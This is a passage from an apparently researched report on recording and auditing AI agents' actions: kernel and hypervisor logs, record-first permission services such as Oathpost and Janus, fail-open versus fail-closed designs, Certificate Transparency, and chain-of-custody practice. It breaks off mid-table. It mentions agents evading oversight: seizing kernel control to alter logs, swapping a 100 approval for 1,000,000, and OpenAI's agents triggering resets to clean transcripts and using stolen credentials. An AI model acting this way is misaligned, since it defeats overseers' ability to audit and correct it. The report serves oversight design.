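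OmniLog recorded every system call in eight common applications, with an average overhead of 3.2% on Arm and 3.6% on an ordinary x86 computer. Linux's standard audit system had eight to nine times as much overhead. These results suggest that the high overhead of complete kernel logging comes largely from inefficient software.

But the hypervisor only stores what the kernel reports. OmniLog therefore works well against an agent with ordinary user rights, because the kernel records the agent's actions and the agent can't alter the record. If the agent gains control of the kernel, OmniLog still preserves the earlier entries, but Gandhi and colleagues treat every entry written after such a takeover as worthless. In the accountable virtual machines described earlier, by contrast, the program beneath the operating system writes the log itself.

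### Comparing the placements

The costs below come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses | Who controls it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its actions and the reasons it gives for them | Anything it leaves out | The agent | Extra text for the model to write |
| Harness | Tool names, arguments and the point in the session | Actions that don't begin as tool requests, and much of what programs do once started | The operator, and the agent if it can change the harness | About 48 microseconds per event in the 2026 design by Bindschaedler and colleagues |
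| Gateway | The full content of traffic routed through it | Everything that takes another route | The operator's network or IT team | About a millisecond per model call for the 2026 Hearsay proxy |
| Kernel | Files opened, programs started and connections made | Work within a program's memory, most content, the purpose of an action, and events dropped under load | The operator, and anyone who gains full control of the system | 6.6% for NoDrop in 2023, and 9.5–15% for WinSeal |
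| Hypervisor | In OmniLog, the system calls that the kernel reports | Whatever the kernel misses or, once compromised, chooses not to report | Whoever runs the physical machine | 3.2–3.6% for OmniLog in 2023 |

The harness and kernel logs are the most useful pair for an operator that wants to check its own agent. The operator can use the harness log to understand the agent's actions and the kernel log to find actions that the harness didn't record. The agent should run without administrator rights, because otherwise it may be able to change both logs.

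As in the email case, a regulator checking the operator gains much less from this pair, because the operator controls both recorders. Moving the recorder lower, even into the AI chips, helps only if someone other than the operator controls it. On a rented machine, the cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and could keep entries that the operator can't delete. But with a design like OmniLog, the operator's kernel would still decide which entries the cloud company receives.

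## A permission service that answers only after writing the record

OmniLog stores an entry before it lets a program's request to the operating system proceed, and HardLog does the same for a few critical events. An agent's tool calls can follow a similar record-first rule, under which no action may proceed until its record is safely stored. The impossibility argument for self-written logs depends on the audited party being able to act without writing an entry. A record-first rule is meant to prevent this for every action the recorder controls.

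*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests the rule on Oathpost, a service that decides whether an AI agent's tool calls may run. In Shaw's example of the problem, an agent asks to refund 450 dollars. The service allows the refund and the agent pays it, but a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the hash chain still verifies, even though the record of the refund is missing.

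### One tool call, step by step

A client library wraps each of the agent's tools. Before a tool runs, the library sends the permission service a request with its own operation ID. The service then works through these steps:

1. It checks that its policy is up to date and reads counters, such as how often the agent has made this call.
2. It looks up the tool in a PostgreSQL database.
3. It evaluates the policy with two separate engines, which must agree on every rule.
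4. It checks approvals, budgets and emergency stops.
5. It adds the decision to the customer's hash chain in the database and waits for the database to confirm.
6. It builds the answer and sends it.

If the service can't store the decision, it returns error code 503 ("service unavailable") instead of a decision. It creates the answer only after the database has confirmed the entry, so it can't accidentally send one early.

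The confirmation must also mean that the entry will survive a crash. By default, PostgreSQL confirms a change only after writing it to a recovery log on disk. With a faster setting, it confirms the change first and writes it to disk shortly afterwards.

The client library controls what happens when no decision arrives. In the fail-closed setting, it does not run the tool. In the fail-open setting, it runs the tool and writes a gap marker, an entry stating that the call ran without a decision. The marker contains much less than a normal record, but the library saves it to the client's disk before the tool starts and delivers it to a central collector later. Oathpost defaults to fail-open, so an operator who wants fail-closed has to select it.

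### Five properties of a complete record

Shaw defines completeness through five properties:

- **Answer recorded:** if a client received a decision, the chain contains exactly one record of it, with the same outcome.
- **Single record:** no request has more than one decision record.
- **No phantom record:** every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent.
- **Chain intact:** the entries are numbered without gaps and every hash is correct.
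- **Fail mode honoured:** a fail-closed call runs only after a recorded permission, and every fail-open call that runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker.

The first property expresses the record-first rule. Let r be a request, out(r) what the client received in reply, and C the chain:

If out(r) = decision(e), then e occurs exactly once in C, op(e) = op(r) and eff(e) = told(r).

Here op is the operation ID, eff(e) is the outcome written in entry e, and told(r) is the outcome that reached the client. Nobody can check this from the chain alone, because told(r) exists only on the client's side. Shaw's test program therefore kept its own list of requests and answers, which made the client a second writer. After each run, a checker compared that list with the chain.

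### Thirteen kinds of fault

Each test run lasted 75 seconds, with about 30 requests per second. In most runs Shaw caused a fault after 20 seconds and repaired it after 40. The 13 faults included killing or freezing the database, slowing or cutting the connection to it, and filling its storage. Shaw also killed the permission service, and killed or froze the policy engine and Redis, the program that holds the counters. Shaw did five runs for each fault and five without any, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

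The table shows the totals for a selection of faults. Each row except the last covers 11,139 requests.

| Fault | Decision received | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Answered after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 8,536 | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
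| Evidence storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission service killed three times per run | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Redis killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| All 70 runs | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

The checker found no returned decision missing from the chain, no request with two records and no record without a request. Every chain passed verification. When the storage filled up, the service kept answering for a few seconds until it had used the remaining space, and then refused every request. It usually recovered within a second of the repair.

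The 125,112 successful trials are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A decision is most likely to disappear in the fraction of a second around a crash, and Shaw caused most of the faults only five times each. It is also possible for a checker to report no errors because it can't detect them.

To rule that out for the first property, Shaw switched PostgreSQL to the faster setting and killed it in five more runs. This time, 7 decisions that clients had received were missing after the restart, at least one in every run. Clients had received them between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it. All five chains still verified because the lost entries were the newest.

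The order of the steps was the same in these runs, so writing first isn't enough if the write can disappear in a crash. The weakened runs don't show that the checker would catch duplicate or phantom records. Shaw wrote both the service and the checker, so an independent repetition would make the result more convincing.

### Why the chain lists decisions and not executions

The faults did produce the opposite mismatch. For 287 requests, the chain recorded a decision but the client received no answer in time. In one more case, the database saved a permission just before it failed, and the service refused the request because it never got the confirmation.

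Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time the client library had stopped waiting. Under the fail-closed setting, the tool would not have run, although the chain records it as allowed.

A crash can cause a mismatch between records and answers whichever the service produces first. If it crashes after the database confirms the entry but before the answer reaches the client, there is a record without an answer. Answering first could leave an answer without a record, which is worse for an auditor looking for unrecorded actions. Writing the record first prevents that error but can still leave the other, so an entry that allows a 450-dollar refund doesn't prove that anyone received the money.

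Proving that requires a record from the client or from the system that made the payment. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this with an agent whose tool calls were interrupted by crashes and other faults. After a crash, the full system checked the target system's records for whether the change had taken effect, and it recovered in all 300 trials of one comparison. Without this check, the outcome remained unclear in all 100 trials where the crash came after the change.

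A refusal after a saved decision can also cause double counting, because if the client retries, the service may treat the request as new and record it again. Shaw found this weakness by reading the code, but it didn't occur in the tests.

### What gap markers add

Shaw tested the fail modes with the real client library in 20 further runs, killing the database, the permission service or Redis in 15 of them. Across the 17,810 calls, no fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission, and every fail-open call that ran left a decision record, a gap marker or both.

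Database crashes produced 62 gap markers, and permission service crashes produced 41. An auditor can use these markers to identify the calls that ran without a decision. An ordinary fail-open log would omit those calls.

The Redis crashes produced 65 markers for calls that also had a decision record. The service was still working but slow, so the library timed out after two seconds, wrote a marker and ran the tool. The service then finished and recorded its decision. Both entries are accurate, but an auditor who adds up governed and ungoverned calls will count these calls twice.

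Shaw suggests two untested repairs. The client could send its deadline with the request, so that the service refuses the request once the deadline has passed. The gap marker could also name the decision that the client stopped waiting for.

The client library must write the gap markers. Until it delivers a marker, the only copy is on the client's machine, where an agent with enough access could delete it. Shaw didn't test whether markers survive a client crash.

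### The cost of waiting for the record

At 20 requests per second, the service took an average of 28.6 milliseconds per decision. Adding the entry to the chain took 12.9 milliseconds of that, or about 45%.

The service could give one customer's agents a median of 58.5 decisions per second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. The rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions per second over five repetitions. The tests ran on one Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use, so results on a production server could be quite different. If each agent makes one tool call every two seconds, 58.5 decisions per second would be enough for about 117 agents, provided their calls don't come in bursts.

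The limit exists because the service locks the end of a customer's hash chain while it adds an entry, so other requests from the same customer have to wait. The lock lasts about 13 milliseconds per entry, which allows roughly 77 entries per second per customer. Each customer has a separate chain, and four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

Waiting for the disk accounts for only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Most of the rest is probably spent preparing the entry and passing messages between the service and the database. The faster but unsafe database setting raised throughput only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions per second, well within the variation between repetitions. On this machine, using that setting would risk losing records for almost no gain in speed.

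Moving the database further away would matter more. Shaw estimates that 3 extra milliseconds on each exchange with the database would roughly halve the limit. One possible improvement is to write several entries to disk at once and hold all their answers until the write finishes. This would keep the record-first rule, but Shaw hasn't measured it.

### Receipts, tool classes and held actions

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) argues that no queue or cryptographic proof can avoid the choice between speed and safety. If a service answers before it stores anything, a crash right afterwards erases the evidence. Beshane's prototype therefore lets the caller choose and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record is durable.

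On an Apple M4 Pro with four threads, the prototype handled 27,193 requests per second when it didn't wait for the disk, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for the disk on every record, it handled about 242 per second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Most of that delay is spent waiting for the disk, unlike in Shaw's service, so how much the rule slows a service depends a lot on the hardware and on what else happens during a write.

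If a write fails, Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. A client that keeps its receipt can later ask the operator to produce the matching entry.

Tracekit, a recorder by Ghosh that Shaw describes, blocks tools in its closed class if the component that signs records is unreachable. Tools in the open class still run, and the signer writes a signed gap record afterwards. Ghosh killed the recorder 30 times in each mode without losing an acknowledged call, but points out that such a test can't reveal losses from delayed disk writes.

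All three designs so far record a decision or a call. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that can also hold back the action itself. A proxy in front of the tool server doesn't forward a call with outside effects until the record of the decision is durable. Like Oathpost, Janus can also work through a client library, but then a client that ignored a refusal could still act.

Arslan killed parts of Janus 225 times at chosen points, and Janus resumed and reached the correct outcome each time. In a separate test, killing and restarting the log writer 81,033 times over 72 hours caused no integrity violations. Waiting for a decision and its record added a median of 5.39 milliseconds to a step under light load, and 13.46 milliseconds when eight steps ran at once and the log was fuller.

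A record stored on only one machine can be lost when a backup takes over. In another test, Arslan killed the main copy of the log during writing, and one of 40 confirmed writes was missing after a second copy took over. An operator that switches to a backup after a failure would therefore need to store the record in both copies before the action goes ahead.

Janus also had a flaw that complete recording didn't prevent. An agent could ask a person to approve a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 before the person answered, and use the approval for the larger sum. The log contained every step in the right order. The audit program accepted the log because it checked each decision separately and never compared the approved amount with the final one. Arslan fixed this by tying each approval to the exact proposal, then found and closed five ways around the first fix.

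### The case for fail-open recording

A fail-closed recorder can stop all the work that depends on it. When Shaw killed the database, about nine in ten fail-closed requests sent during the outage got no decision. Slowing the database by adding 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction was almost as bad, and only 354 of 2,882 requests sent during the fault got a decision.

A short interruption does little harm when an agent is drafting a report. But if the agent is disconnecting a hacked server or helping a customer on the phone, an interruption may do more damage than a missing log entry.

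Xu's results also show that strict evidence requirements can slow a system and leave actions unresolved. The full system ran at about one-seventh of the speed of a fail-open version. When Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved, because the system doesn't mark an action as finished without evidence. Refusing calls without valid authorization had no measurable effect on speed by itself, so the slowdown came from the machinery for storing records and recovering from faults.

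*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's staff and products use AI models. The gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers as well as live voice support, rejects a request if it can't check the caller's access or complete a required data-protection check. But the paper also holds that "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage," so traffic continues if monitoring fails.

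PayPal's gateway first kept new usage records in a queue in memory and silently lost them when the queue was full, retries ran out, a server shut down or a client disconnected early. Sasidharan and colleagues replaced the queue with a log that the proxy writes for every connection, including rejected and interrupted ones. Like the queue, the new log doesn't hold up requests. A proxy crash can still lose entries, but only a few seconds' worth.

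NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agent runs, follows the same principle. An error in the recorder must never interrupt the agent (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026, *NovaFabric*). The software notes dropped records in a health file that accompanies the log.

An evaluation of an earlier version, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), found that recording had appeared to succeed while losing three entire streams of evidence. In another bug, the recorder failed when measuring a streamed reply, and the code that protected the agent from errors discarded the event. In both cases, a gap marker would have shown the auditor that something was missing without stopping the agent.

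Fail-open recording also gives anyone who wants to act unrecorded a reason to break the recorder. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents tried to trigger resets to clean up their transcripts. Under a fail-closed rule, an agent that broke the recorder would also block its own tool calls. But an outsider could then stop every agent in the company by overloading the log.

### Setting the rule by how consequential the tool is

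An operator can use different rules for different cases. Tracekit sets the rule by class of tool, and Oathpost sets it by the agent's role. Janus sorts actions by whether they have an outside effect, whether someone can undo or compensate for them, and whether the system can hold them back. During an outage, an operator could let an agent search documents and write gap markers, but refuse payments and deletions.

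This answers much of the case for fail-open recording, because urgent work usually includes some reversible actions. The hard part is classifying the actions. A shell tool can list a folder or delete it, so the operator must either treat every shell command as dangerous or examine each one. Reading a file may also look harmless until someone investigates a leak, as with the salary file in the Copilot example.

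Some actions are both urgent and hard to undo, such as shutting down a system during an attack. The operator has to decide before an outage whether delaying such an action would be worse than leaving it unrecorded. Allowing the action without a record and marking the gap in the log seems reasonable if a person can review the action soon afterwards.

### What the record-first rule assumes

The permission service can record only the calls that reach it, so an action that bypasses it leaves neither a decision nor a gap marker. A refusal also works only if the client obeys it, unless a proxy or something similar controls access to the tool.

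The operator must be honest as well. Shaw tested crashes and outages, but not an operator who wants to remove evidence. Such an operator could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covered them, and Shaw's exports had up to several hundred uncovered entries at a time. In Beshane's design, whoever holds the signing key can suppress records that the system hasn't yet sealed into a batch. In Janus, whoever holds the log's key can write an entirely false history that passes every check.

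Signed receipts help only if someone outside the operator's control keeps them. *CATP* commits its decision record before a tool runs and issues a receipt afterwards, but the receipt can't prove that the machine followed that sequence or that its operator was honest. In Beshane's design, a retained receipt could expose a deleted entry, but the client that holds it is often the operator's own agent. The receipt would be harder to avoid if the recipient of the action refused to proceed without one.

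## Certificate Transparency: browsers that reject unlogged certificates

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to an encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts them from any authority on its list, so anyone who obtains a false certificate for Google from one of those authorities can pose as Google. In 2011, an intruder made false certificates at a certificate authority whose own records did not show them all. The main browsers now also reject a certificate unless there is evidence that it has gone to public logs, under a system called Certificate Transparency.

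### The certificates DigiNotar couldn't find

The authority was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued certificates for government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), dates the break-in to June 17, 2011. On July 1 the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on July 10 made the first false certificate.

DigiNotar found 128 false certificates on July 19, when a daily test that had stopped working ran again. The test reconciled the certificates issued with the company's administrative records. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists two more batches, of 129 and 75. DigiNotar revoked all 332 and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion.

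The daily test had missed a certificate that worked for any address ending in google.com, probably because the certificate was missing from both of the lists that the test compared. Its serial number survived only in a deleted database file, which Fox-IT later recovered.

The logs were little help because the logging program ran on the same servers, where the intruder had full administrator rights. Fox-IT found log entries for 531 false certificates but could obtain only 333 of the certificates. For the other 198, the log contained a name but no serial number, which an authority needs to revoke a certificate. These entries had low record fidelity. Another server's log had a gap of about eight hours, presumably because the intruder had switched logging off. Fox-IT concluded that the absence of suspicious entries was no evidence that nothing had happened.

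### The requests that browsers left behind

A different log provided evidence that someone was using the Google certificate. Browsers at the time checked whether a certificate was still valid by sending its serial number to the authority that had issued it. DigiNotar's status server recorded the serial number, time and IP address of each request.

Between July 30 and August 29, the server answered "good" 654,313 times to requests about the false Google certificate. The requests came from 298,140 addresses, and 95% of them originated in Iran. Fox-IT concluded that an attacker had redirected people there to false Google sites and probably intercepted passwords and email. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't send these requests.

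DigiNotar owned this log too, but its entries recorded requests from strangers' browsers, and the intruder couldn't control whether those browsers sent them. The log also contained requests for eight other serial numbers that Fox-IT couldn't match to any certificate. Four of these appeared in none of the recovered databases. They may belong to further false certificates, but Prins points out that security researchers could also have sent requests with made-up numbers.

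Nobody used this evidence in time. The attack became public on August 28, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had displayed. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, but not for most other websites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29, and Fox-IT began monitoring the status requests for unknown serial numbers on August 30.

The status server had made things worse by answering "good" for serial numbers that were missing from DigiNotar's records, as the standard prescribed. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the answer for those serial numbers to "revoked", so any browser that checked the server and enforced its answer would reject the unrecorded certificates. But this still relied on the records of a company that had lost control of its servers. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on September 3, and a court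 declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

### How a certificate gets its receipts

Certificate Transparency puts the record in public logs, which anyone can read. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the first version, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards, published as RFC 6962. It usually works like this:

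1. The authority prepares a draft of the certificate, marked so that browsers will reject it, signs it and submits it to several logs.
2. Each log checks that the draft comes from an authority it recognizes. It immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay.
3. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate, where they serve as receipts.
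4. When a browser connects to the website, it checks the logs' signatures on the receipts. If there aren't enough valid receipts, it refuses the connection.
5. Each log adds its new entries to a Merkle tree and signs the new root.
6. Monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that the owner of a website didn't request.
7. Auditors check that the logs have kept their promises and haven't rewritten or hidden earlier entries.

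The log's signature covers the contents of the certificate, so an attacker can't copy a receipt from a genuine certificate into a false one. Laurie and colleagues treat a wrongly issued draft as equivalent to a wrongly issued certificate, so an authority that signs a draft can't excuse the log entry by saying it never issued the final certificate. Logs must keep the whole chain of signatures behind each certificate, which shows who is responsible. They may not impose conditions on reading or sharing the entries.

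The 2013 text requires browsers to reject any certificate without a valid receipt. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) replaces it and lets each browser decide how much evidence to require. It adds advice to treat each log as a trusted third party, because a dishonest log could show different versions of itself to different readers. It also doubles the estimate of how long a false certificate could be in use before anyone can inspect it, from one maximum merge delay to two, because a log may publish a root that is already one delay old.

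### Browser rules in 2026

Both documents are experimental specifications, so in practice the browsers' own rules apply. Chrome requires receipts for all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 30, 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency* site. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must have different operators.

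Firefox has required essentially two receipts on desktop computers since February 2025, as Keeler announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox 145 brought Certificate Transparency to Android. Apple's devices also require at least two receipts and otherwise refuse the connection, according to the policy text in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*.

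The rule has exceptions. A company can set Chrome to skip the check for some certificates, and Firefox doesn't apply it to authorities that a user or employer has added. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if it hasn't received a fresh list of approved logs for 70 days. Tong (2026) notes in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* that Firefox has the same limit. Both browsers are therefore fail-closed while the list is current and fail-open once it is too old.

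### Why leaving out the entry no longer helps

Certificate Transparency avoids the main problem of self-written logs because Chrome rejects certificates that haven't been logged. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, and Google doesn't count this as a violation of its rules for authorities. But a false certificate that browsers reject is of little use to an attacker.

Suppose a browser accepts certificate c only with receipts from two logs, L₁ and L₂, run by different operators:

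accept(c) ⇒ receipt₁(c) and receipt₂(c)

If operator i is honest and its log works, then:

receiptᵢ(c) ⇒ c appears in Lᵢ within the maximum merge delay

If a browser accepts a certificate that never appears in either of the two logs whose operators promised to include it, each operator must have broken that promise or lost control of its signing key. A hash chain has no comparable rule to block unlogged actions, so an agent's deletion of backups takes effect whether or not the agent logs it.

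The intruder at DigiNotar could still have attacked people under this system. The false Google certificate had a genuine signature from a trusted authority, so the logs would have accepted it and returned receipts. But the certificate would then have been public. Pierre Barre, who developed software for such logs, mentioned 24-hour deadlines in a reply to Keeler. With a 24-hour deadline, Google could have found the certificate by about July 12, even allowing for an old root, which was before the large-scale attack began on August 4.

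The guarantee covers the certificates that these browsers accept, not every certificate that an authority has signed. An attacker could still use an unlogged certificate against software that doesn't check receipts.

### What the logs have caught and how they fail

A public log entry helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses the address for a service that looks up websites' addresses. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, publicly reported several of them on September 3, 2025, about a year and a half after the first was issued and while three were still valid. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) acknowledges that the company learned of them from outsiders and says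 it has no evidence of abuse. Cloudflare is a large internet security company, so smaller website owners are unlikely to do better without a monitoring service.

Logs themselves can go wrong. To keep logs from growing forever, operators divide them by date, so that each log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period. In May 2025, DigiCert's Wyvern 2026h1 log turned out to contain certificates outside its period. In *Wyvern 2026h1 contains certificates beyond expiry range*, Ayer (2025) reports trying a few of the affected websites in Safari on an iPhone or iPad and getting certificate errors. Visitors couldn't connect normally to those websites, even though the owners had done nothing wrong.

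An outdated list can have the same effect. A developer's report, *CT Log List (assetVersion) Failing to Update on iOS 14/15*, describes Apple devices that rejected several large Chinese websites because the devices had an old list of logs. Chrome's 70-day limit reduces this risk by turning off the protection in browsers that haven't updated.

Browser companies can remove a bad log from their lists. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows removal at any time and any reason. Google tests whether logs are available and show everyone the same entries. Apple requires 99% uptime and forbids conflicting versions of a log. Removing a log could break many websites at once, so Chrome still counts receipts the log issued before it was removed, as long as the certificate also has one from a log in good standing.

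These rules give browser companies a lot of power over who can run the logs. Firefox bases its list of logs on Google's, so a decision by Google can affect both browsers.

Browsers usually trust the receipt without checking that the log contains the certificate. Keeler explains that Firefox verifies the logs' signatures but not the Merkle tree proofs. Two dishonest log operators could therefore sign receipts for a certificate they never publish. In version 2.0, the preferred method is for the website to supply the proof, because asking a log for it would reveal which website the user is visiting. Keeler largely agrees with an earlier critique that the design is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides, but still considers it useful.

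Barre suggests that logs could check one another. If browsers trust six logs and require two receipts, the attacker has to keep the hidden certificate away from the four honest logs for as long as it is in use. Barre's own software, CompactLog, adds a certificate to the tree before signing the receipt. This applies the record-first rule to a public log and removes the period in which a receipt is only a promise. Barre says CompactLog handles 3,000 to 4,000 certificates per second and nearly always responds within a second.

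Public logs also let browsers check whether a certificate has been revoked without contacting the authority that issued it. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox now does this by downloading a compressed list of all the revoked certificates in the logs. This protects users' privacy, but the authority no longer receives the kind of record that revealed the attack on Iranian Gmail users.

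### A receipt for a refund

Laurie and colleagues note in "Certificate Transparency Version 2.0" that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, as long as the log has a rule for what it accepts. The IETF's SCITT architecture (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) applies it to signed statements, such as a supplier's description of a piece of software. A service checks a statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Unlike a certificate's timestamp, a SCITT receipt proves that the log already contains the entry.

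An outside payment company could use such receipts to control an agent's refunds:

1. The agent's harness signs a statement with the recipient, the amount of 450 dollars and a request number that it will use only once.
2. Two log services, neither run by the operator, record the statement and return receipts.
3. The harness sends the refund request to the payment company with the statement and both receipts.
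4. The payment company checks the receipts, compares the statement with the request and makes sure that nobody has used the request number before. If anything is missing or different, it refuses.
5. An auditor gets the list of entries directly from the log services.

A refund receipt should work only once, unlike a certificate, which a website presents millions of times. Without the request number, an agent could log one refund and use the receipt to pay it ten times.

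The payment company has its own record of the refund, but an auditor can ask for that record only if they know which company the agent used. If every payment company demanded receipts from the same few logs, the auditor could find all the agent's payments there, including those made through a company the auditor had never heard of.

This would be harder to introduce than Certificate Transparency. A few browser companies decide which certificates work for most people, but an agent may use thousands of tool servers and payment services. An agent that wants to avoid the log can choose a service that doesn't require receipts, and a company that introduces the rule alone may lose customers. Even with few browsers involved, Chrome's rule first applied to certificates issued almost five years after the 2013 specification, and Firefox didn't follow until 2025.

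Payments are also private, while certificates are meant to be public. The logs could store only a hash of each statement, but then a monitor couldn't spot a suspicious refund. The auditor would have to ask the operator for the statement and compare it with the hash. If the operator refused, the auditor would still know from the hash that the statement exists, so the operator couldn't omit it silently.

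A receipt doesn't prove the statement is true either. The payment company can check the amount and the recipient, but not whether the customer returned the goods or a manager approved the refund. If the log services go down, a payment company that insists on receipts also has to stop paying refunds, even when the agent has done everything correctly.

### Actions that need nobody's acceptance

The receipt rule works because a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, but many of an agent's actions take effect without anyone else accepting them.

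| Action | Who has to accept it | What a receipt rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay through an outside company | The payment company | Block unlogged payments through that company |
| Use the operator's own tool server | The operator | Constrain the agent, but not a dishonest operator |
| Email someone outside the firm | The recipient's mail server | Block unlogged email only to servers that enforce the rule |
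| Read or delete a file on its own machine | Nobody outside the operator | Nothing, unless a separate storage service controls the file |
| Reason about a task | Nobody | Nothing |
| Calculate on the operator's own chips | Nobody | Nothing |

Requiring receipts only partly works for file reads. A storage service could require one before releasing a salary file, which would have closed the gap in Copilot's audit log if the receipt named the file. But once the agent has a copy, it can reread the file without another receipt. An agent with disk access may not need the storage service at all.

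An agent can also get around the rule by exploiting a flaw in the service's software, which can let it skip the receipt check as well as the password check. Requiring receipts might still have blocked some of the requests that OpenAI's agents made with stolen credentials at Hugging Face.

An agent doesn't send its reasoning to anyone who could reject it. A payment company could require a written explanation with every request, but it could not tell whether the explanation was complete.

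A cloud company could refuse to start a rented machine until the customer logs the purpose of the job. Once started, however, the machine can run a different calculation without further permission, and a laboratory that owns its chips doesn't need the cloud company's permission at all.

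## Police body cameras, chain of custody and how law treats missing records

When an agent deletes a file on its own machine, no outsider can require it to record the deletion first, so a later investigator has only the records that somebody happened to make. Courts have long dealt with this problem. They have detailed procedures for protecting records after collection, but much weaker rules for cases where nobody made a record.

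### Chain of custody

Chain of custody is the documented history of a piece of evidence. NIST's *chain of custody*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires the name of each person who handled the evidence, the time of each transfer and the reason for it. For digital evidence, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), an international standard also known as ISO/IEC 27037, defines the four kinds of work in its title. An investigator who wanted the 40-entry log from the opening example would proceed roughly as follows:

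1. Identify the server that holds the log and document where it is.
2. Collect the server itself, or acquire the log by making an exact copy.
3. Hash the copy immediately.
4. Store the hash where nobody who handles the copy can change it.
5. Write down every later transfer, such as handing the copy to an auditor.

*Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) recommends that if the case management system can't protect the hashes, the examiner send them to a computer that someone else controls, or print them and give the paper to someone else. Hashing smaller blocks of a file separately helps if the file later fails its check, because the block hashes show which part has changed. Guttman and colleagues consider hash chains useful, but think a blockchain is too much work for most evidence units.

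The preservation guide lists four weaknesses in a chain of custody. Someone may change the evidence before hashing it, or change it afterwards and overwrite the stored hash. An outdated hash function may let a forger make two versions with the same hash. Accidents may damage the evidence or the hashes. All four arise after somebody has collected the evidence. That scope is reasonable for such a guide, but an investigator can follow every step and still give the court a perfect copy of a log with no record of the deletion.

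The definitions of custody start at collection. In NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, a separate entry for forensic scientists, custody runs from an item's "point of collection" to its return or disposal. ISO/IEC 27037 describes its procedures as "essentially reactive" and leaves out forensic readiness, the planning an organisation does to make sure useful records will exist.

### A camera with a record button

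Police body camera footage has a strong chain of custody, but the rule about what gets recorded is weak. About 29,500 members of the New York City Police Department (NYPD) have body cameras. NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026) explains that an officer can stop a recording but can't pause or mute it. At the end of a shift, the officer puts the camera in a docking station, which uploads the encrypted video to cloud storage that only authorized users can open. Some camera systems also hash each video, and Guttman and colleagues recommend passing that hash along with the footage.

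Police officers usually decide when their body cameras start recording. The NYPD requires officers to start recording before any police action, such as answering a call or stopping a car. It also forbids them to record some encounters, including conversations with confidential informants and interviews with victims of sex crimes. A record is therefore complete if it contains every encounter that the rules require officers to record, and the officer has to judge on the spot whether an encounter is one of these.

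The officer also chooses a category for each video, which determines how long the department keeps it. New York keeps homicide videos indefinitely, arrest videos for five years and all others for 39 months. If the officer chooses the wrong category, the department can delete a video early without anyone breaking into the storage.

Accurate labeling of body-camera videos doesn't ensure that officers record the incidents they should. In an audit of Philadelphia's 22nd police district, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) found that officers had put 97% of the videos it reviewed in the correct category, but only 28% of the incidents that required a recording had one.

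### Ten randomized experiments

Discretion over the camera may also affect how officers behave. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten experiments with 2,122 officers in eight police departments. The researchers randomly assigned 4,915 shifts to be with or without cameras. On camera shifts, officers were supposed to record every encounter with the public from the moment they left their vehicle, and to tell people they were being recorded. On the other shifts, they were not supposed to wear cameras.

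Cameras had no overall effect on the use of force across the ten sites, but their effect varied widely depending on whether officers had followed the protocol.

| What officers did | Sites | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol on both kinds of shift | 3 | 37% lower |
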